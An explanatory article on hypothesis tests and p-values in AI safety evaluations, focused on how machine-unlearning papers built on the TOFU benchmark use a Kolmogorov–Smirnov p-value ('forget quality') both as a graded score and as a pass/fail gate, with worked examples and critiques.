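# Hypothesis tests used as scores and pass/fail gates in AI safety evaluations

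## What a hypothesis test reports

A hypothesis test is a statistical check of whether a set of data would be surprising if some exact claim were true. The claim is usually that there is no difference, for example that a drug works no better than a sugar pill or that two machines cut rods to the same length. Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the main versions in the 1920s and 1930s, and much of experimental science has relied on them since. Researchers who evaluate AI systems for safety often use them to compare two models, such as one model before and after some safety treatment. Some also use the test's output as a graded score for how well a method works, and others use it as a gate, which a model passes if no significant difference is found. Both uses lead to errors that are hard to see without knowing what a test computes.

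### Two models and a thousand prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, more often gives harmful answers to dangerous requests. The evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random from a large pool for A and another 1,000 for B, and a grader marks each answer harmful or harmless. A gives 30 harmful answers and B gives 42. B may be the more harmful model, or it may have happened to get requests that were more likely to elicit harmful answers.

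The *null hypothesis* is the exact claim that the test assumes when calculating how surprising the data are. Here it is that A and B have the same underlying rate of harmful answers. The *test statistic* is a single number that measures how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. The simplest choice here is the gap between the two counts, 12. To find out how often chance produces a gap that large, the evaluator can pool all 2,000 graded answers, shuffle them, split them into two groups of 1,000 and count the harmful answers in each, then repeat this many times. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "A" and "B" make no difference, so any split was as likely as the real one. About 19 percent of the splits give a gap of 12 or more in either direction. That proportion, 0.19, is the *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if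 the null hypothesis is true.

To reach a verdict, the evaluator also chooses a *significance level* before seeing the data, by convention often 0.05. If the p-value falls below that level, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant. The difference in this example is not significant, and the 72 harmful answers would have to split about 27 to 45 for it to become so.

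An evaluator can make a Type I error (a false alarm), which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, or a Type II error (a miss), which is failing to reject one that is false. The significance level is the largest share of true null hypotheses that the procedure would reject over many repetitions, as Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. It therefore limits false alarms only in the long run, and it doesn't limit misses, which are often the more serious mistake in safety work. Virginia Tech's textbook chapter *Hypothesis Tests in Depth* gives the example of a climber whose null hypothesis is that his equipment is safe. A false alarm would stop him from climbing with safe equipment, while a miss would let him climb with unsafe equipment.

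A test's *power* is its probability of avoiding a miss when the true difference is of a stated size. If A's true rate were 3 percent and B's were 6 percent, a test with 1,000 prompts per model would detect the difference a little under 90 percent of the time. If the true rates were 3 and 4.2 percent, the rates the evaluator observed, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. So "not significant" was the likely result here even if B really is worse by that much.

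The difference of 1.2 percentage points is the *effect size*, which measures how large a difference is in units that do not depend on how much data the evaluator collected. (With 300 and 420 harmful answers out of 10,000 each, it would still be 1.2 points.) The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent *confidence interval* from −0.4 to +2.8 points, where a positive number means that B is worse. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe a helpful way to read such a range. An evaluator can test a difference of any size, not only zero, and the interval contains the values whose own p-values are above 0.05. The "95 percent" describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true difference or does not. If the assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way over repeated studies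 contain the true difference.

### What a p-value is not

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar write in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* that the drafting took months and exposed points of intense disagreement, though they concede that nothing in the statement was new. They trace the project to George Cobb, a mathematics professor, who asked why so many schools teach the 0.05 threshold. The answer was that scientists and journals use it, and they use it because their schools taught it to them.

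The statement sets out six principles. The first is that p-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. The other five are warnings. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Scientific conclusions and policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Researchers should disclose every analysis they ran. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and by itself it is a poor measure of evidence.

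The 0.19 is not the probability that A and B are equally harmful. The calculation assumes that their rates are equal, so it cannot also show how probable that is. If the evaluator knew that B was a copy of A with some of its safety training removed, it would be almost certain before the test that the two rates differed at least slightly, yet counts of 30 and 42 would still give 0.19.

A large p-value does not support the null hypothesis either. Greenland and colleagues point out that any p-value below 1 means that some other hypothesis fits the data better. In the example, a difference of 1.2 points fits best. A difference of 2.4 points fits about as well as no difference, because both are 1.2 points from the observed value. If the p-value of 0.19 supported the claim that the models are equally harmful, it would equally support the claim that B is about twice as harmful as A.

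The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of a difference, because it depends on the precision of the measurement too. Greenland and colleagues describe two imaginary trials that both find a difference of 3 units. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error (the typical chance error in the estimate) of 2, and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1. Differences of different sizes can also have the same p-value. A difference of 12 with a standard error of 4 also gives 0.003.

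A p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not just the null hypothesis. The shuffling above assumed that A and B got separate random draws of prompts. If both had answered the same 1,000 prompts, their answers would be paired by prompt, and the evaluator would need a different test. If the evaluator had tried five graders and reported only the one with the most convenient p-value, no formula would make that p-value valid.

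People with training make these mistakes too. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such statistics. In one of them, 80 percent of methodology instructors and about 90 percent of research psychologists gave at least one wrong answer to six true-or-false questions about a significant result. Work with Australian students is more directly relevant to safety gates. When a non-significant result was presented as a test, 39 percent of the students took it to mean "no effect", compared with 13 percent when it was presented as a confidence interval.

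### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, step by step

A yes-or-no grade doesn't record how harmful an answer is. Suppose the grader instead gives every answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is now that the two models' scores come from the same distribution, and a common test for this is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Five answers per model are far too few for a real evaluation, but enough to work through the test by hand.

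Suppose A's scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and B's are 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With all ten values sorted from low to high, each model gets a cumulative curve that starts at 0 and rises by one fifth at each of that model's scores. The height of the curve at any point is the share of that model's answers scoring at or below it. The test statistic D, or *KS distance*, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Here D is 0.6, because at a score of 0.35 A's curve has reached 4/5 and B's only 1/5. D always lies between 0 and 1.

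The last step converts D and the sample sizes into a p-value. *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) sets out the exact method, which counts the possible orders of As and Bs in the sorted list. If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, every order is equally likely. Five As and five Bs have 252 possible orders. Each order can be treated as a walk that steps up at an A and down at a B. D is 0.6 or more when the walk gets three or more steps from its start, which happens in 90 of the 252 orders, so p is 90/252, or about 0.36. Because only the order matters, the test works for any continuous distribution.

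For large samples there is a shortcut, which Smirnov found. With n values in one sample and m in the other, compute λ = D × √(nm/(n + m)). Then

p ≈ 2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …).

The approximation can be rough. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, the manual page for the KS test in a widely used Python library, gives an example with samples of 105 and 95 values drawn from the same bell curve. D is 0.11, and the exact p-value is 0.54, while the approximation gives 0.59. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (Viehmann, 2021) quotes a complaint from the 1950s that the approximation was "highly inaccurate" at sample sizes where the exact count was already laborious to do by hand. Computers have mostly removed the problem, and by default SciPy attempts the exact count whenever both samples have fewer than 10,000 values.

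In the formula, quadrupling both sample sizes has the same effect on p as doubling D. In the hand-worked example, a D of 0.6 was unremarkable. *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample*, a manual page from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example with almost the same D, 0.6003, but with 249 values in one sample and 79 in the other. With samples that large, any D above about 0.18 is significant at the 0.05 level, so the test easily rejects the null hypothesis.

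The KS test can detect any kind of difference between two distributions, not only a difference in averages. In another example, NIST compares two sets of random numbers drawn from bell curves centred on zero, one much wider than the other. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01. This breadth appeals to researchers who want to know whether two models behave alike in every respect, but a significant result does not show what the difference is or whether it matters.

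### A score and a gate

In AI safety, the KS test has been used most prominently in machine *unlearning*. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their records. The data to remove are the *forget set*, and the training data to keep are the *retain set*. Researchers judge success by comparison with a *retrained model*, which is trained without the forget set. Unlearning is wanted because retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, but researchers can retrain on a small scale to check a cheaper method. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns about all of them and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. (The paper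 calls its standard the retain model, since it only has to go through a short final stage of training on the retain set.) *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

Maini and colleagues run a KS test between the unlearned model and the retrained one and use the p-value as a measure of "forget quality", where higher is better. This is the first of the two uses, a graded score, and researchers compare methods by it, ranking a method with a p-value of 0.6 above one with 0.2.

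The second use, the gate, depends only on whether the result is significant. A developer measures *uplift*, the improvement in performance that access to an AI model brings, by comparing people who have the model's help on a dangerous task with people who do not. Or the developer compares a new model with an old one on a benchmark of harmful requests. In both cases, the model passes if the difference is not significant.

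The two uses resemble two older ideas that modern practice has run together. For Fisher, as Lytsy and colleagues recount, the p-value measured the strength of evidence against a null hypothesis in one particular case. Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for acting, with error rates that hold over many repetitions. The score looks like Fisher's idea, except that it runs in reverse: Fisher counted a low p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis, and the score counts a high one as evidence for it. The gate looks like Neyman and Pearson's rule, but with a significance level of 0.05 and no requirement on power, it controls false alarms and leaves misses to luck. A small, noisy study gets a model through more easily than a large, careful one. (Equivalence tests, which make "the difference is too small to matter" the thing to prove, turn this around.)

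Hypothesis tests are still useful for checking whether the data reveal any difference at all, particularly when the null hypothesis could be exactly true and a departure of any size would matter. For example, when an engineer moves a model to new servers, its weights stay the same, so its answers should not change. A significant difference, however slight, is a reason to look for a bug. For unlearning, the question is whether the forget set still influences the model, and a difference can have other causes. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports that a test comparing two samples of models also flagged models that had never seen the forget set, because they were trained with a different batch size or half as many steps. Those models did differ from the retrained one, but the difference had nothing to do with the forget set.

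## Forget quality: a p-value used to score unlearning

When Maini and colleagues released TOFU in January 2024, researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a language model had forgotten something. Many checked whether the model could still reproduce the original answer. A model can fail that check and still hold the information, for instance because it has learned to decline the question or because it would answer only if the question were worded differently. Maini and colleagues wanted to compare the unlearned model with one that had never seen the data, so they needed a setting in which training such a model takes little compute.

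### The invented authors

GPT-4 wrote the 200 biographies from a prompt that fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre, awards and parents' occupations. In an early trial without those details, most of the authors it produced were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used the words "tides" and "whispers". The authors are fictional, so a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the 4,000 questions and answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, raised the overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

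The forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, or 1, 5 and 10 percent of the total.

Each unlearning method gets two scores. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model still handles questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so a near-zero result on any one pulls the whole score towards zero. *Forget quality* is measured on the forget set.

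### The truth ratio

Forget quality starts from one number per question. For every question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase gives her primary literary genre as historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives it as romance. The *truth ratio* is

R = [average over the five wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/L)] ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/L)

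where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer after reading the question, and L is the length of that answer in tokens (words or pieces of words).

The exponent removes the effect of length. If a model gives each of the ten tokens in the correct paraphrase a probability of 0.6, the whole paraphrase has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and the tenth root brings this back to 0.6. Suppose the five wrong answers get 0.42, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 on the same scale. Their average is 0.30, so R is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, which means the correct paraphrase scores twice as high as the average wrong answer. A model that was never trained on text about Montenegro might give the correct paraphrase 0.33 and the wrong answers an average of 0.30, for an R of about 0.91.

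These invented figures are close to real ones. In *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the truth ratios of a model trained on all the authors peaked near 0.57, while those of the retrained model centred on about 0.90.

The ratio uses a paraphrase of the answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. It also detects when a model no longer recites the answer but still assigns it a higher probability than the alternatives.

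### From truth ratios to a p-value

With 20 authors to forget, the unlearned model and the retrained model each produce 400 truth ratios. Maini and colleagues compare the two collections with the KS test and report its p-value as forget quality. They calculate it from a formula equivalent to the first term of Smirnov's series. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula reduces to the version in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026):

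p ≈ 2 × e^(−nD²)

With 400 questions, p stays above 0.05 as long as the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is under about 0.096, but with 40 questions it stays above 0.05 even when the gap is 0.30.

Maini and colleagues rejected absolute probabilities because these can differ between two models that were not trained on the forget set, such as two retrained from different random seeds. They rejected the overlap between generated and reference answers because two very different answers can have the same low overlap. They did not use the t-test or the Wilcoxon test because these compare averages or medians, and they wanted to detect any difference in the distributions. Ideally, they would train many unlearned and many retrained models and test whether anyone could tell the two groups apart, and a 2023 NeurIPS competition had asked for more than 500 copies. That takes too much compute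 for large language models, so TOFU uses one model of each kind and treats the questions as the sample.

These are good reasons to compare whole distributions of truth ratios, but the KS distance already does that, and they don't justify converting that distance to a p-value. The paper's appendix comes closest to a justification when it calls forget quality "a measure of the confidence" that the two distributions are the same. A p-value cannot measure that confidence, because its calculation assumes that the distributions are the same. The conversion does provide a ready-made cutoff at 0.05.

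To show that the score behaves sensibly, Maini and colleagues give three p-values:

- 0.9003 for two different models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi, both trained on the retain set and tested on it. Models with the same training data should look alike.
- 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a single Llama model trained on the retain set, comparing its truth ratios on the retain set with those on the forget set.
- 2.428 × 10⁻¹⁹ for two Llama models tested on the forget set, one trained on the retain set and the other on everything. This is the comparison that matters for unlearning, with a model that has forgotten nothing.

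It is unclear which pairs of models the three numbers belong to, because a table in the appendix lists the same numbers, rounded, for different pairs. In that table, the model trained on everything gets 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ and a model with random weights gets 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹. Either way, a model that remembers the authors gets a tiny score.

The appendix also reports p-values for the base model, which are harder to reconcile with the score's intended meaning. Maini and colleagues expected a high p-value because this model had never been fine-tuned and so had no information about any of the authors. It scored 0.1650 on the smallest forget set, 0.0297 on the middle one and 0.0031 on the largest. They count all three as high, but by the usual cutoff the base model fails twice. It has nothing to forget, so its difference from the retrained model must have another cause, perhaps that only the retrained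 model was trained on 180 or more similar biographies.

### One paper, two readings

Maini and colleagues then tried four simple unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. The first, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less likely. Two others add a term to preserve performance on the retain set, and the fourth teaches the model to reply with some version of "I don't know".

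Maini and colleagues plot forget quality against model utility, so a higher p-value counts as a better score, but in the text they also use 0.05 as the threshold between failure and success. On the smallest forget set, every p-value for Phi was below 0.001 and none for Llama was above 0.01. Training Phi for twice as long did not bring any method above 0.05. On the larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values but became useless in the process. One began a sensible sentence about a writer's plans and ended up repeating "running running running". Maini and colleagues concluded that none of the four methods worked.

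They also noticed that a broken model could get a high forget quality score. A model that outputs gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, and its truth ratios may then resemble those of the retrained model, even though it is nothing like a model that never saw the data. They guarded against this by measuring utility on a second axis, where a broken model should score low.

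### How later papers read the score

Within months, new methods scored above 0.05. In *RKLD*, Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024) first strengthen a model's memory of the forget set to find which tokens become more likely, then train the original model to make those tokens less likely. They call a p-value above 0.05 "significant forgetting", although in statistics it means that the test found no significant difference. They also rank methods by p-value, comparing each at the point in training where its p-value first peaks.

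Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) also use the p-value as both a pass/fail test and a score in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Their method teaches the model several plausible false answers to each question. They define success as a p-value above 0.05, yet they average p-values over three training runs, mark the highest in bold and choose their settings with a formula that includes the logarithm of the p-value. In one experiment, the p-value on the largest forget set fell from 0.74 with five false answers per question to 0.25 with ten. That is a large drop in the score, but 0.25 is still above 0.05, so Mekala and colleagues describe the forgetting as effective. One false answer per question also meets that standard, with a p-value of 0.06.

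Other papers use the p-value only as a score, with no pass/fail cutoff such as 0.05. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and blocks forbidden words as the model writes. The paper states that a higher p-value indicates better forgetting and highlights the top two scores in each column. Zhai and colleagues also leave the weights unchanged, but adjust the model's internal activity when a question concerns the forget set. They report p-values of 0.96 for forgetting 10 authors and 0.58 for 20. These correspond to KS distances of about 0.050 and 0.055, calculated with Smirnov's full series, which p-values this high require. A distance of 0.050 would have given a p-value of about 0.70 with the 400 questions for 20 authors, so most of the fall from 0.96 to 0.58 comes from the larger forget set.

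The table gives the scores these four papers report for their own methods on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The last column gives their scores for negative preference optimization (NPO), which is similar to gradient ascent but gentler, and which most papers use as a baseline. A dash means a paper's main results leave out that forget set.

| Paper | Reading of the p-value | Own method (2 / 10 / 20 authors) | NPO (2 / 10 / 20 authors) |
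|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | grade and gate | 0.97 / 0.79 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.39 / 0.40 |
| Mekala and colleagues | grade and gate | 0.94 / 0.26 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.24 / 0.68 |
| Deng and colleagues | grade | 0.16 / – / – | 0.003 / – / – |
| Zhai and colleagues | grade | – / 0.96 / 0.58 | – / 0.79 / 0.29 |

Each paper's own method beats NPO in that paper, but NPO's scores vary widely between papers. On the smallest forget set, NPO passes comfortably in two papers and fails badly in a third. On the largest, it scores from 0.29 to 0.68, a wider range than most of the gaps that authors present as progress. Gradient ascent scores vary just as much. On the smallest forget set with Llama 2, gradient ascent never scored above 0.01 for Maini and colleagues, and it scored 0.007 for Deng and colleagues, 0.24 for Mekala and colleagues and 0.40 for Wang and colleagues. The papers used different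 learning rates, training lengths and stopping rules, so comparing forget quality across papers tells us little. Authors still make that comparison. The NPO scores in the last row come from an earlier paper by Fan and colleagues, whose setup Zhai and colleagues followed. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) also takes its baseline scores from an earlier paper and compares them with a single run of its own method.

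Some of the variation comes from tuning on the score. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, the user sets the strength of the intervention with a single number. Forget quality on the 10-author set is 0.965 at −2.0, 0.545 at −1.6 and 0.713 at −2.5, while model utility barely changes. The headline result uses −2.0, where the score peaks. A p-value chosen because it is the highest of many no longer has its standard meaning, and when it is used as a score, it partly reflects the search for the best setting.

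The smallest forget set has 40 questions, so the KS distance can only move in steps of 1/40. Only a few p-values are therefore possible, and the same ones keep appearing in different papers. The score of 0.1649 that Deng and colleagues report for Llama 2 corresponds to a distance of 10/40. The p-value is 0.0541 at 12/40 and 0.0286 at 13/40, so a single step separates a pass from a fail. Deng and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing which words to block, and three alternatives to their standard choice scored exactly 0.1649 even though the models behaved quite differently. Overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.41 under one of the three, almost the same as for the retrained model, and 0.02 under another, which blocked every word of the original answer.

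### Nonsense that passes

The loophole that Maini and colleagues described mattered in practice, and model utility did not close it. In the experiments of Mekala and colleagues, NPO looked like a success on both measures. On the largest forget set, its forget quality was 0.68 and its model utility was 0.64, slightly above the retrained model's 0.62. But another language model judged only 20 percent of its answers to questions about the forgotten authors to be coherent and consistent with the question. Asked about the profession of one author's father, the model produced a string of word fragments. Model utility did not reflect the damage because it excludes the forget set, and forget quality did not because it is computed only from the probabilities of sentences written in advance, not from the text the model generates.

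Mekala and colleagues responded with two new measures. One is the share of plausible answers just mentioned. The other fills a real gap, but it again uses a p-value as the score. It runs a gibberish detector on the answers of the unlearned and retrained models, then compares the two sets of detector scores with a KS test. NPO gets a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, and their own method gets 0.92.

A similar problem appeared in a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired 400 synthetic faces with invented addresses, health records and criminal histories, and tested whether models could forget some of these profiles. They report the logarithm of the p-value, where 0 is perfect. Gradient ascent on one model scored −0.03, almost the same as retraining, but the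 resulting model's average utility was 42.5 out of 100, compared with 88.6 for the retrained model.

### Logarithms and composites

Ma and colleagues then use the p-value in an overall forgetting score. They rescale the p-value's logarithm so that the worst result becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The rescaled value makes up half of the score, and three measures of how much private information can still be extracted or detected make up the rest. With this kind of rescaling, adding a worse model to the comparison can change the scores of the other methods.

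They also describe the p-value as a gate, and treat two different cutoffs, a p-value below 0.05 and a logarithm below −5.0, as the same. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −1.3 in base 10 and −3.0 in the natural base, so the cutoffs disagree in either base. Training the smaller of their two models to refuse questions gave a log p-value of −4.7, which fails by the first cutoff and passes by the second. There was good reason to fail it, because an attack that guesses whether a model was trained on particular data scored 64.2 against it, compared with 12.3 against the retrained model.

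*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) defines forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value. On that scale, the two scores of Zhai and colleagues become −0.02 and −0.24, the 0.05 threshold is at −1.3, and a model that has forgotten nothing scores near −19. Methods that pass cluster at the top, and most of the axis shows differences among failures. A plain scale puts every failure in a thin strip above zero and spreads out the passes. Wang and colleagues use both in one chart, with a plain scale above a dotted line and a logarithmic one below it. The choice of scale determines which differences look important, and nothing about forgetting gives a reason to prefer either. The 2025 paper's main criticism of forget quality is that it depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the original wording or the paraphrase as the correct answer.

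### Current use

The p-value is still widely used, but papers disagree on how to read it. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) treats it as a score, with a higher value signifying "more complete forgetting", and so does *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which calls it the forgetting score. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats it mainly as a pass/fail gate. It credits one method with satisfying the criterion and describes another as "near-significant", meaning that it almost passed. The survey also says the test compares the unlearned model with the original model instead of the retrained one. If it did, the score would be reversed, because a model would get a high p-value by forgetting nothing.

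Some researchers test unlearning methods on the TOFU data without using the p-value. *KUDA* (2026), for example, scores forgetting with "Forget Efficacy", which combines several direct measurements of the model's answers on the forget set.

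## Why a p-value does not measure the size of a difference

Researchers who rank unlearning methods by forget quality assume that a higher p-value means a closer match to the retrained model. The p-value also depends on sample size, which the next section covers, so each comparison here is between models tested on the same number of questions. The argument against the assumption has three premises:

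1. A score for unlearning should rise as the unlearned model gets closer to the retrained one.
2. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the two models' truth ratios came from exactly the same distribution.
3. When the data would not be surprising, differences between p-values are mostly chance.

If all three premises are true, high p-values do not measure closeness. Few people would dispute the first. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar requirement, that a metric give the retrained model the best possible score and a model that has unlearned nothing the worst. The second premise is the definition of a p-value, and the third needs a proof.

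### What a perfect method would score

In their appendix, Maini and colleagues define the p-value as the smallest significance level at which the test rejects the null hypothesis. A perfect method produces truth ratios from exactly the same distribution as the retrained model's. The null hypothesis is then true, so a test at the 0.30 level rejects it 30 percent of the time. By the definition, the test rejects at that level exactly when the p-value is 0.30 or less, so the p-value has a 30 percent chance of being 0.30 or less. The same reasoning works for every other number between 0 and 1.

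When the null hypothesis is true, p-values are *uniform*, meaning they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. (This is approximate for KS p-values, which come in steps.) A perfect method is as likely to score between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.8 and 0.9. Its average score is 0.5, and it fails the 0.05 cutoff one time in twenty. It would rarely score 1.00. The retrained model gets that score in tables such as the one in Zhai and colleagues because it is compared with itself, which gives a KS distance of zero.

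If two perfect methods get independent p-values, the chance that the p-values differ by at least d is (1 − d)². The two p-values are the coordinates of a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the points where they differ by at least d fill two triangles in opposite corners, with a combined area of (1 − d)². For p-values of 0.96 and 0.58, d is 0.38 and the chance is 0.62², or about 38 percent, so a table that ranks the first method above the second could easily reflect only noise.

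Zhai and colleagues report those two scores for a single method on two forget sets, so nobody has ranked one above the other. Their paper also compares methods on equal terms. With 20 authors to forget, its method scores 0.58 and LUNAR, a rival that also redirects the model's internal activity, scores 0.47. The scores of two perfect methods would differ by at least 0.11 in 79 percent of cases.

This calculation is idealized. Real methods are imperfect, and their p-values are not independent because researchers compare all of them with the same retrained model. The KS calculation also treats the two sets of truth ratios as separate random samples, although both models answer the same questions. A question with an unusual truth ratio in one model probably has an unusual one in the other, which brings the two curves closer together and pushes p-values towards 1. If so, a score of 0.58 is a somewhat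 worse sign than the uniform distribution suggests. Randomness in training pushes p-values the other way, because two models trained on the same data from different random seeds still differ a little.

Repeated runs give a rough check. *Temper-Then-Tilt* reports scores for five seeds per method on Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 authors to forget, SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367 with the same settings each time. Four of the ten possible pairs differ by 0.38 or more. A perfect method would almost never score 0.003, so some of the spread must come from real differences between the runs. A single run could have put SimNPO near the top or bottom of a table. Scores were steadier for the paper's own method with 10 authors to forget, staying between 0.79 and 0.97.

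### Ranking by p-value and ranking by distance

Using the p-value as a score has a good defence. With fixed sample sizes, the KS p-value depends on the data only through the KS distance D, and it falls whenever D rises. In the approximation 2 × e^(−nD²), for example, D is the only variable once n is fixed. Ranking models by p-value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by D, so anyone who accepts D as a measure of closeness has to accept the p-value ranking.

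The defence works for single runs. P-values do contain information about closeness, and the argument from premises is wrong if it is taken to mean that they contain none. The defence also shows that switching to D would not remove the noise, because two perfect methods would still get different values and be ranked in the same order. But the gap between them would look smaller. Scores of 0.58 and 0.47 look like a clear win for the first method, but they correspond to distances of 0.055 and 0.060. Where the curves are farthest apart, they differ by 22 questions out of 400 for one method and 24 for the other, which few readers would call progress.

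The conversion from D to a p-value has other costs. The table gives exact p-values for two samples of 400 truth ratios.

| KS distance | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | above 0.999 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.30 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The p-value compresses differences at both ends of its range. Reducing the distance from 0.08 to 0.06 raises the score by 0.31, but halving it from 0.04 to 0.02 raises the score by only 0.09. Cutting the distance from 0.30 to 0.20 closes a third of the gap, but the score is still zero to six decimal places. A researcher working on a hard case could make steady progress for a long time without seeing it in the score.

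The p-value also has no natural unit. A KS distance of 0.06 means that the shares of questions at or below some truth ratio differ by 6 percentage points between the two models. A p-value of 0.47 can't be translated into a difference this way, and a 0.1 increase in the p-value corresponds to a different change in KS distance depending on where it starts.

This matters as soon as researchers average scores, because the average of several p-values need not rank methods in the same order as the average of the distances behind them. The results in *Temper-Then-Tilt* contain a reversal of this kind. With 20 authors to forget, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, has an average score of 0.065. IdkDPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, averages 0.020. By this measure gradient difference is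 better. But one of its seeds scored 0.322 and the other four scored 0.002 or less, while IdkDPO's scores ran from 0.005 to 0.030. Converted back to distances, IdkDPO averages about 0.109 and gradient difference at least 0.126, so IdkDPO is closer to the retrained model. (The seed that scored 0.322 was also one of the two used to choose the method's settings.)

Finally, a p-value is easy to read as a pass/fail result. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts a p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting, partly because 0.05 is a widely accepted threshold in hypothesis testing. With 400 questions, a gap of 38 questions passes and a gap of 39 fails, though nothing about privacy or memory justifies putting the cutoff there.

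A reader who sees only a distance of D = 0.055 cannot tell whether chance could easily have produced it, but a p-value of 0.58 shows that it could. This is a good reason to report the uncertainty in D, but it doesn't make the p-value a better score.

### Ten models trained on growing shares of the data

*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds generated portraits to TOFU's invented authors to study unlearning in models that handle both images and text. The researchers considered adopting TOFU's forget quality but worried that a hypothesis test was an unusual and possibly confusing way to evaluate a model. They tested the score on models whose correct order they thought they knew.

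They split their dataset at random into ten equal parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. They then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the last model, which served as the standard. A model trained on 90 percent of the data should resemble the standard more than one trained on 10 percent does, so scores on a good measure should improve steadily as the share grows.

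The KS p-value did not keep the expected order. It was the same for the models trained on 10 and 20 percent of the data, and it was out of order around 60 and 80 percent. The Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances did keep the order. Both take account of each whole distribution, while the KS statistic, D, depends only on the widest gap between the curves. Dontsov and colleagues concluded that the p-value may not be the best choice and used the Jensen–Shannon distance instead.

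The p-value may not have been at fault. If all ten models answered the same questions, the defence above applies, and the p-values can be out of order only if the KS distances (D) are too. The problem around 60 and 80 percent would then lie in D, so reporting D instead of the p-value would not have fixed it. D is the widest gap between two curves, and the location of that gap can move as the models change, so D may be a less steady guide than a measure that uses the whole distribution.

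The 10 and 20 percent models could have tied for either of two reasons. D changes in steps, so the two models may have exactly the same distance from the standard. They should also have been the farthest from the standard, and converting D to a p-value hides differences between large distances. With 400 questions, distances of 0.30 and 0.35 both give p-values below 10⁻¹⁵, which would look identical on an ordinary chart.

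All this depends on the evaluation set being fixed, and Dontsov and colleagues do not state which questions they used. If each model answered only questions from its own share of the data, the sample size grew from one model to the next, and the p-value would have changed even if D had not. They also describe only one model per share, so randomness in training may have disturbed the order. The other two distances stayed in order for the same models, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiment is good evidence that the score can put models in the wrong order. To find out why, someone would have to repeat it with several models per share, a fixed set of questions, and D reported beside the p-value.

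### A score with no direction

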